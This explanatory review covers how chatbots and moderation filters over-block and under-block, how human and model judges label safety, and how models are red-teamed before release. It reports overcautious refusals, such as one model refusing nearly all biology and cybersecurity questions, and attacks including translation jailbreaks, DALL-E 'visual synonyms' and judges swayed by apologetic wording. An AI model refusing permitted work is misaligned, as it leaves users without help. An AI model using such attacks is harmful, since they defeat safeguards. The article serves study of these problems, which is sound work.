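Dialect causes similar errors. Mahomed and colleagues cite earlier research in which software for detecting toxic language wrongly flagged African American English.

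### Has over-blocking fallen?

Chatbots refuse requests on controversial but lawful subjects less often than they used to. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a US think tank, gave each of eight models 64 prompts on subjects such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. Some prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting it. The think tank had run a smaller version of the test on three companies' models in February 2024.

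| Company | Accepted, 2024 | Accepted, 2025 | Arguments, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% | 100% | 58% |
| Google | 46% | 91% | 100% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% | 100% | 68% |

The set of prompts grew between the two rounds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 2025 test also accessed the models through their APIs. The think tank compared the APIs with the chat windows on 12 prompts per model and found no significant difference, but Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that moderation was consistently stricter in web chat interfaces. Ordinary users may therefore meet more refusals than the table shows.

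Another way to measure over-blocking is to use harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The widely used XSTest set has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest and scores refusal and harm separately, because a model that does not refuse may still not give the requested help.

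The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score on the safe ones. In the think tank's test, xAI's Grok 4 accepted all 64 prompts, a few months before Grok began digitally undressing real people on request. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, and adds 15 prompts that a well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the time. According to its title, the refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly.

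Results for 2026 models depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, very rarely refused harmless prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But Fable 5 also had filters for dangerous subjects, which passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on about 8% of tasks in one independent test, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

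For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a deliberately wide safety margin on cybersecurity and said its filters would continue to block some harmless uses. The filters still made fewer such mistakes than those for Fable 5 did at launch. Over-blocking has fallen for political argument and everyday requests, but the most capable models have new restrictions on scientific and security work. It is unknown whether over-blocking has fallen equally for all groups, because the large identity audits used systems from 2024 or earlier.

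### What filters miss

The filters that block too much harmless text also let a lot of hate through, especially when the writer avoids obvious insults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows results for two datasets, each half hateful and half harmless. In Civil Comments, the comments are long and the hostility is open, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

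| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

OpenAI's service missed about a quarter of the open hate and more than half of the implied hate. Google's missed almost none of the open hate, but only because it also flagged most of the harmless comments. In a third collection, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although 200 of them were harmless. Most of the services often missed hate against disabled people.

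Filters on social media have similar gaps. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that the automatic filter on Twitch, a live-streaming site, flagged only 22% of hateful messages at its strictest setting. For hate based on race, ethnicity or religion, the figure was 12.3%.

A single system can make both kinds of error on closely related requests. In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) describes informal tests of GPT-4. When she entered a quotation from a Malcolm X speech that contained a racial slur, she received only a content warning. When she uploaded a screenshot of the same quotation, the chatbot explained it. OpenAI's image generator drew a Pakistani person in response to a request that used a slur.

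#### Languages other than English

Safety training and testing have concentrated on English, and safeguards can fail when a user writes in another language. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) summarises the main evidence. In a 2023 study, researchers used Google Translate to put harmful English prompts into languages with little training data, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. A later study tested four models in ten languages, and all four gave significantly more unsafe answers outside English.

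GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 79% is not a usable estimate for current models. It does show that a model can refuse reliably in English and still fail badly in other languages. A company that publishes a single safety score, based mostly on English prompts, would not reveal such a failure.

Translating an English test into more languages only partly solves the problem, because it leaves out local slang and forms of abuse. Zaghouani and colleagues therefore collected 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts cover 11 subjects, including self-harm, radicalisation and child exploitation, and average fewer than nine tokens. They use the standard written language, however, so a model that handles all of them safely might still miss a threat in Gheg or Tosk, the main dialects. The collection is intended for future tests and includes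 no results for any model.

### Choosing between the two errors

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M how bad it is to miss a harmful item, and B how bad it is to block a harmless one. Blocking is better when pM > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + M).

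If missing a harmful item and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, the filter should block anything with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%, even though 99 out of 100 items just above it are harmless. If a wrongful block is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 75%. Tests on labelled examples can supply the probabilities, but not how bad a miss (M) or a wrongful block (B) is. Someone has to decide that, for example by judging how many blocked history lessons are acceptable to stop one call to violence.

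A badly chosen threshold can waste much of a classifier's ability to tell hateful text from harmless text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in a collection of implied hate but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate.

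A better classifier can reduce one type of error without increasing the other, as OpenAI's newer CSAM classifier did with wrongful flags. Changes to a model's behaviour sometimes reduce one type but increase the other. In cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

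A looser policy can be hard to distinguish from a better one. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average violation score fell by 0.06 for hateful posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model mostly became more lenient rather than better at telling the two uses apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have become slightly better at distinguishing them, but the change also makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

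### The free-expression case against broad filters

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, accepts that companies need safeguards but objects to rules that are vague or broader than necessary. It applies a standard from international human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, serve a recognised purpose and go no further than that purpose requires. In 2025, seven of the eight companies it studied had rules on hate speech. Only Mistral AI stated precisely which groups its rules protected, and none explained what legitimate purpose the restriction served. The think tank fears that chatbots will narrow public debate as more people use them to find information and write.

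*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that removing a political deepfake can interfere with the free-speech interests of the user who posted it. It also argues that platforms should apply the same rules to harmful content whether or not AI produced it.

The best reply is that companies have freedom of expression too. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that US law protects AI-generated content as speech, but also treats a decision to refuse content as editorial judgement. If so, a law forcing a company to generate content it would rather refuse would probably be unconstitutional. Users who are refused can also write the text themselves or try another model.

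That reply settles what a government may order, but some refusals may still be unreasonable. Switching to a competitor also helps users less when its filter has the same faults, as all five systems did with text about non-Christian religions.

### The case for caution

Where a mistake could kill many people, a company has good reason to accept many wrongful blocks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends Fable 5's filters on these grounds. The author argues that if the filters pass about 5% of a user's requests to a weaker model, the realistic alternative is for the user to have only the weaker model. The company should then work to reduce the 5%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

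The strongest objection is that the blocks mainly affect people who work in the dangerous field, including those who protect others. A near-total refusal to discuss biology affects vaccine researchers far more than novelists, and a security engineer who can't get help with a flaw may leave it open to attackers. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to verified researchers in some fields, which partly answers this objection, but independent researchers and students may find it harder to qualify.

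The risk of severe harm, such as from biological weapons, also does not justify wrongly blocking milder content, such as a story about disability that a filter mistakes for self-harm. Self-harm is a real danger, but blocking discussion of it can cut off people who need to talk. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) examines how moderation systems flag transcripts of real therapy sessions, in which trauma and abuse are normal subjects.

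For less serious content, a company can warn the user instead of blocking the request. A study publicised by the University of Chicago recommends this where possible, along with clearer rules and a way to appeal. A warning would delay a screenwriter requesting a violent scene by only a few seconds, but it would not stop someone who wanted to use a recipe for nerve gas.

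## How human judgements become the standard

Companies usually calculate a filter's recall and false positive rate from a sample of items that people have labelled. Any mistakes in the labels carry over into the results. If a rater labels a threat as harmless, a filter that catches it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

### How a label is made

Raters work from guidelines, which turn the written policy into questions about a single item. Many raters know such rules from working as moderators. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who work with online content, 24 of whom both moderated it and labelled data.

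Before they start, raters practise on examples and compare their answers. Managers can later mix in test items with known answers to find raters who need more training. Several raters label each item independently, and a senior reviewer can settle cases where they disagree. If raters keep disagreeing about the same rule, the policy writers may need to revise it and have earlier items relabelled.

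*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these steps for VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six trained clinicians reviewed 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each. They used a 30-item form and did not know which chatbot they were rating. After every 30 conversations, the researchers measured agreement again to check whether the clinicians' standards had drifted apart.

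The three clinicians used the form to rate five aspects of each conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings. In 113 cases two outvoted the third, and in the one case where all three differed, the psychologist's rating decided.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote seven yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses to people with psychosis, tried them on practice items and rewrote the definitions that caused disagreement. Two raters then judged 64 responses separately and discussed their differences until they agreed, instead of taking a vote.

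### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when they rarely agree on what is harmful. If two raters each mark 10 of 100 responses unsafe but have only five of those in common, they still agree on 90% of the responses.

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
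| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 responses, or 90%. But two people who marked 10% of responses unsafe at random would both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. If each rater had marked 50 responses unsafe and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

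In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and human experts agreed on 78–87% of judgements about harmful counselling, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. At those values, chance alone would have produced agreement on more than 60% of the items.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 also means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Neither measures whether the raters are right, since they can misread the policy in the same way.

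### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes, made when a rater misreads a sentence or stops paying attention. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations for *DICES Dataset*. In one part of the dataset, they discarded the work of 19 of 123 raters. Some had worked suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label.

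Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the DICES ratings and looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often. This check alone could remove careful raters with uncommon views, so the team inspected each flagged rater's answers before excluding anyone.

Other disagreements come from an unclear policy. In the VERA-MH study, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, which suggests that the clinicians sometimes read the form quite differently. Bentley and colleagues want clearer definitions, particularly for guiding users to human help. A company can test whether a rule is unclear by rewriting it and asking raters to rate again. If they then agree, the wording was probably the problem.

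Better wording cannot remove disagreements over values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes, they agreed poorly on all eight of the five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want.

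The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a response made clear the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, because they reserved high scores for responses that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. A more precise rule could lead them to give the same score, but whoever wrote it would have to decide which of them was right.

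The psychiatrists also disagreed more about responses on suicidal thoughts and hallucinations (their scores were on average about 0.60 points from their mean) than about those on ADHD (0.46). The gap is modest, but the labels were least reliable on the topics where a bad response could do the most harm.

The VERA-MH clinicians agreed with each other much more than the psychiatrists did, with an alpha of 0.77. This is probably partly because they checked for specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis line, while the psychiatrists had to rate the degree of qualities such as empathy. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and may have had similar ideas of good practice.

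### How labels vary between groups of people

Companies commonly collect three to five ratings per conversation, too few to compare groups of raters. The DICES dataset has far more ratings for each of its conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the larger part, 173 raters in the United States and India labelled 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the smaller part, 123 raters in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations.

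In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 reliable raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. They chose the conversation as an illustration, and each group had only about 25 people, so the gap is not typical of the whole dataset.

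Across all the conversations, neither the raters' ethnicity nor their gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two mattered. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. A company that balanced its raters only by gender could miss both patterns.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports similar work on generated images. Its DIVE dataset has 1,000 prompt-image pairs and 637 raters, recruited in 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement among the raters was low, at 0.24, partly because the team favoured images on which trained raters had already disagreed.

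The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a randomly chosen woman would give an image a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the figure was 0.57. The gaps narrowed when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image.

Small average differences between groups of raters can still change decisions about particular images. In simulations of five-rater panels judging the 450 images chosen for possible bias, an all-Black, all-Latinx or all-South Asian panel would probably flag 24 to 28 images that a panel drawn from the other raters would pass.

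Raters trained in safety policy missed many of the biased images that the DIVE raters considered harmful, as did two guard models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether those raters missed the images because of the policy or because of their own experience.

### Whose answer should count

#### The majority

A majority vote works well against random mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Voting is also cheap because the company does not need an expert for every item.

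Majority voting works badly when the answer depends on who is voting. Given the shares of White and Black raters who judged the lynching conversation unsafe, a random panel of five White raters would have about a 25% chance of a majority for "unsafe", and a panel of five Black raters about an 84% chance. Adding more raters from the same group to each panel would make each result more certain but would not bring the two closer.

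#### The expert

An expert can apply a long policy consistently and give a reason for the ruling. In the smaller part of DICES, one trust and safety expert labelled each conversation and a group of five experts checked the label. The final label differed from the majority view of ordinary raters in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while in 4% the reverse was true.

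A company that relied on the majority's labels would have treated many policy violations as acceptable, but the experts' labels would have been a poor guide to what its users find harmful. DIVE also shows that trained raters can miss harm that others see, and the three psychiatrists show that experts may not agree on an answer.

#### The spread of views

The remaining option is to record how many raters chose each label, and who they were. Jafari and colleagues argue for this because an average can describe a position that nobody holds. If one psychiatrist scores a response 2 and another 4, the average of 3 hides their disagreement about how the chatbot should behave. If a company kept the full spread of ratings, it could send an item for review when a minority strongly objects.

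Collecting more judgements per image raises the cost. DIVE paid each rater $22.50 for about 50 images, or roughly 45 cents per judgement. At that rate, three judgements would cost $1.35 per image and 25 would cost $11.25. A filter must still either block an image or let it through, so somebody has to decide how large a minority of raters is enough to block it.

The best choice therefore depends on the question. Experts should decide whether content breaks a technical rule, such as one on weapons, and a majority vote is good enough for clear cases. For hate and stereotypes, where experience affects what people notice, a company should keep the full range of judgements, at least for its test sets, because otherwise it cannot find out which groups its filter fails.

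### OpenAI's clinicians and what specialists add

In October 2025, OpenAI published the results of an expert review of ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses from a new version of GPT-5 and earlier models.

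| Subject | Responses | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, so a 52% drop could mean a fall from 40% to about 19% of responses, or from 4% to about 2%. As in OpenAI's image tests, the conversations were deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use.

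The experts agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. How much of that agreement could be due to chance depends on how many responses they considered undesirable. If they considered half undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

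OpenAI used the ratings to compare models and to see where professionals disagree. Clinicians also wrote ideal responses and helped produce tests that OpenAI runs on new models before release. Outside experts reviewed the definitions in its "taxonomies", detailed guides to good and bad responses that OpenAI uses to train and evaluate models. The new model scored 91% on OpenAI's automated tests for self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI does not report in the announcement how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians.

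A general moderator can check whether a response includes a helpline or describes a suicide method, but recognising that a kind or sensible response may make an illness worse takes clinical knowledge. Reese and colleagues' criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, treat both agreeing with a delusion and challenging it as faults, since a challenge may make the user look for more evidence that the delusion is true. Many people without clinical training would expect the chatbot to correct the user.

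However, specialists do not all agree on which responses are acceptable. OpenAI's announcement includes a model response to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The response tells the user that no outside force can do this and suggests breathing and other calming exercises. It would probably fail Reese and colleagues' criteria both for challenging the delusion and for giving practical advice.

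Clinicians also lack information they would have with a patient, such as body language and medical history. Jafari and colleagues cite a research review in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Specialists can judge whether a response follows good practice but cannot reliably predict what a particular user will do after reading it.

### Checking a model judge against people

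Human review is too slow for tests with many thousands of responses, so developers often use a model judge. To check it, they give the judge and human raters the same items and instructions, then compare their labels. How often the raters agree with each other is a useful baseline for the judge's agreement with them. The table also includes *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers undesirable behaviour by chatbots, and *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages.

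| Study | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reese and colleagues, psychosis | κ 0.80 | κ 0.56–0.75 |
| Bentley and colleagues, suicide risk | α 0.77 | α 0.77–0.82 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | κ 0.76 | κ 0.71 |
| *MHSafeEval*, counselling | Not given here | κ 0.33–0.39 |
| *IndicSafe*, by harm category | Not given here | κ 0.56–0.71 |

The suicide-risk judges appear to do better than the clinicians partly because the study compared the judges with the clinicians' consensus, which removes some individual errors. When Bentley and colleagues counted one judge, GPT-4o, as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

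Judges that agree well with clinicians overall can still miss serious cases. The four judges caught only 77–85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the most harmful class. Each judge gave nearly the same ratings across five runs, but a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

A judge's accuracy varies with the subject. In *IndicSafe*, kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Kappa varied less between languages, from 0.65 for Marathi to 0.69 for Hindi. A developer who checked a judge only on weapons instructions would overestimate its accuracy on politics.

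Automated judges also differ from one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that look up documents before answering, compared three judges and found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66. Llama Guard flagged fewer responses than the other two. The judges mostly showed the same trends, so comparing two models with the same judge is safer than comparing failure rates from different judges.

LLM judges make some systematic errors. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. A chatbot could therefore get a better safety score by saying sorry more often. Larger judges were not consistently harder to mislead. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that judges broadly followed human ratings of responses but gave inflated scores.

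A developer can use several judges as a jury and take their majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that this helped, but even the best juries remained sensitive to wording. In Reese and colleagues' study, the jury's kappa was 0.74, no better than its best member's 0.75.

### When the judge and the tested model share a blind spot

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and 20 of those contain coded insults that neither the chatbot nor the judge recognises. If the judge catches the other 80, it reports a failure rate of 8% when the true rate is 10%. The developer then trains the chatbot until the judge finds only 10 harmful responses in 1,000. If the 20 coded insults remain, the true rate is 3%, but the reported rate of 1% gives the developer less reason than before to look for them.

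Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. As judges, models overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so better judges may not be more independent.

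Bentley and colleagues recommend against using a model to judge itself or others in its family. This is sensible, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helps less than one might expect. They tested 15 models on true and false statements. The chance that two models both accept a false statement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

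where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false statements, independent errors would coincide 1% of the time. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal values, ρ averaged 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. With those correlations, the shared error would be 4.2% and 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving both error rates would reduce it to 2.0%, so a more accurate judge can be worth more than an unrelated one.

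Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. It is also harder to apply to safety, where few judgements have an exact opposite.

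People therefore need to check a random sample of the responses that a judge passed, as well as those it flagged. If 1% of the passed responses are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewers must also be able to recognise the harm, so a sample being checked for coded insults should go to people who know the code.

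## How moderation expertise is used in testing before release

Moderators who can recognise a coded insult can also help test a model before release. They can suggest what to test, write prompts that resemble real abuse and judge the model's answers. How much they help depends on the stage of testing and on whether the company acts on what they find.

### One test campaign, step by step

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot in English and Hindi, under a content policy that bans hate and harassment. The team first lists the ways people are likely to abuse it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends asking what each risk is, whom it would harm and who or what would cause it. A moderator might add that harassers often act in groups and would want dozens of differently worded messages to send to one victim.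 Engineers know the model's new capabilities, such as searching the web for the victim's address. If the list includes biological weapons, the team also needs a biologist.

Next, the team writes the prompts. Alice, a company that sells safety testing, points out that abusers disguise words with numbers and emojis, and that trust and safety teams already track these tricks. The Hindi prompts need a writer who knows which insults Hindi speakers use. Engineers can then generate thousands of variants from a few hundred handwritten prompts. They should set some prompts aside while the team designs its fixes, so that it can later test the fixes on those prompts.

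The team also has to choose which version of the chatbot to test. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an early version without safeguards can show what the model is capable of, but the results may be out of date by release. A nearly finished version shows what the safeguards let through. Only the public service includes every safeguard, such as account bans, but by then users already have access.

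Engineers give testers access through the ordinary chat window, which is closest to real use, or through an interface that lets a program send many prompts. Moderators are probably most useful in the chat window, because they know what abusers do after a refusal, such as claiming to be a researcher or asking for the same thing in smaller parts.

Testers then label the answers. OpenAI usually asks them to record the prompt and answer, the category, the level of risk and how they decided on that level. This step is the closest to ordinary moderation. An engineer can count a chatbot's insults, but an experienced moderator is better placed to tell a crude joke from a message that would frighten its target. Some harmful answers break no existing rule, so policy writers must decide whether to add one.

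Engineers add safeguards by retraining the model or changing a filter, and moderators can tell them which harmless uses a new rule would block. Outside testers got OpenAI's DALL-E image generator to produce sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

The team then runs the test again. In this invented example, it sends the same 2,000 prompts before and after adding a filter.

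| Severity of the answer | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low, such as a mild insult | 70 | 15 |
| Medium, such as a slur | 25 | 8 |
| High, such as a credible threat | 5 | 7 |
| Total harmful answers | 100 | 30 |

The total fell by 70%, but the number of threats rose from five to seven. That rise could be chance, but a company that looked only at the total would not see that the filter had failed to reduce the worst answers. The team should also send harmless prompts, such as a teacher's question about a slur, to check whether the filter wrongly blocks them.

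Managers decide whether to release a product, since they have the authority to delay it. Moderators can tell them how serious the remaining failures are and how many extra cases the review team could handle after launch. Ahmad and colleagues want outside bodies to set the thresholds, and they also want a way to hold someone accountable for the risks that testers find.

Finally, the company may publish a system card, which can list the versions it tested, when it tested them, the harms it tested for and the kinds of testers it used. Someone who knows how abusers work should review any example attacks before the card is published, because readers could copy them.

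Developers can also reuse the prompts in automated tests of later models. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' prompts. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passed requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or adequately rewritten forbidden requests.

### Testers from outside the company

OpenAI has used outside testers for major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues write that it does so to discover new risks, attack existing safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and get a more independent opinion. OpenAI recruits individual experts and also mentions academic groups, specialist firms and public competitions as sources of testers.

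The choice of testers depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized expertise in natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading pictures and bias mattered more. The 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that OpenAI used an expert in biological weapons to check infographics.

Trust and safety staff have done much of this testing. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that most of the 50 or more experts who tested GPT-4 came from trust and safety or cybersecurity. Other projects have used people without such experience. Anthropic once enlisted several hundred untrained online workers, who attacked a chatbot and judged whether its answers were harmful. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, including beginners who could not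 program, attacked several companies' models.

Outside testers are not necessarily independent. Gillespie and colleagues say that companies may offer experts prestige, free use of a model or job opportunities instead of money. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can also give testers an advantage in their own research or business. Employees have more job security but may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about what they find.

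Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### How organisations limit their testers

A company can recruit good testers and still prevent them from finding many problems. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red teaming or closely related tasks at technology companies and universities and on government projects. One, an expert in crisis management, described the work as testing in advance for harmful output and called it "similar to the content moderators on the internet".

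Testing usually started late. Eleven interviewees said it began after the software had been built, and four said it began just before public release. By then, a serious finding could delay the launch and force expensive changes. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that they should let the people defending the system, called the "blue team", win.

Another tester worked on weather software that used AI. His team got it to produce false disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might be good for social media promotion. When the team also found a way to switch off the sensors that supplied data to the AI, the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

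Companies also limited what testers could look for. The crisis expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms from the government and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said his team discussed only the keywords on its list. This approach measures whether a model avoids certain words, but a chatbot could encourage an eating disorder without using any of them.

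Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it in the ways those colleagues expected. One manager told testers not to bother with methods already described online, assuming engineers would have blocked them. A moderator would have good reason to try those methods anyway, since abusers read the same websites.

Some red teams were too small or junior to push back. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another project's whole red team was four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company wanted regulators to leave it alone, so it aimed to avoid being the least compliant firm rather than to be the safest.

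The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Ren and colleagues found participants partly through referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some examples, such as the weather sensors, concern ordinary computer security more than harmful content. Still, the accounts show why a low number of reported failures may reflect the managers more than the model.

### Human and automated attacks

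Testing by hand is slow, so many teams want software to write some of the attacks. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tried dividing the testing of a shopping chatbot between a person and three AI tools. One tool suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. The human tester chose what to send, read each answer and decided what to submit.

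The testers were 71 university students, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes with the AI tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the tools first.

| | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Tester time per success | about 77 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| Attack strategies tried per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
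| Answers rated high or critical risk | 14% | 43% |
| Typical length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Each time is the 852 minutes that the group spent in a condition divided by the number of successes in that condition. The times leave out the time spent building the tools, but the saving is large. With the tools, 30 students did better and six did worse, while 35 had no success with or without them.

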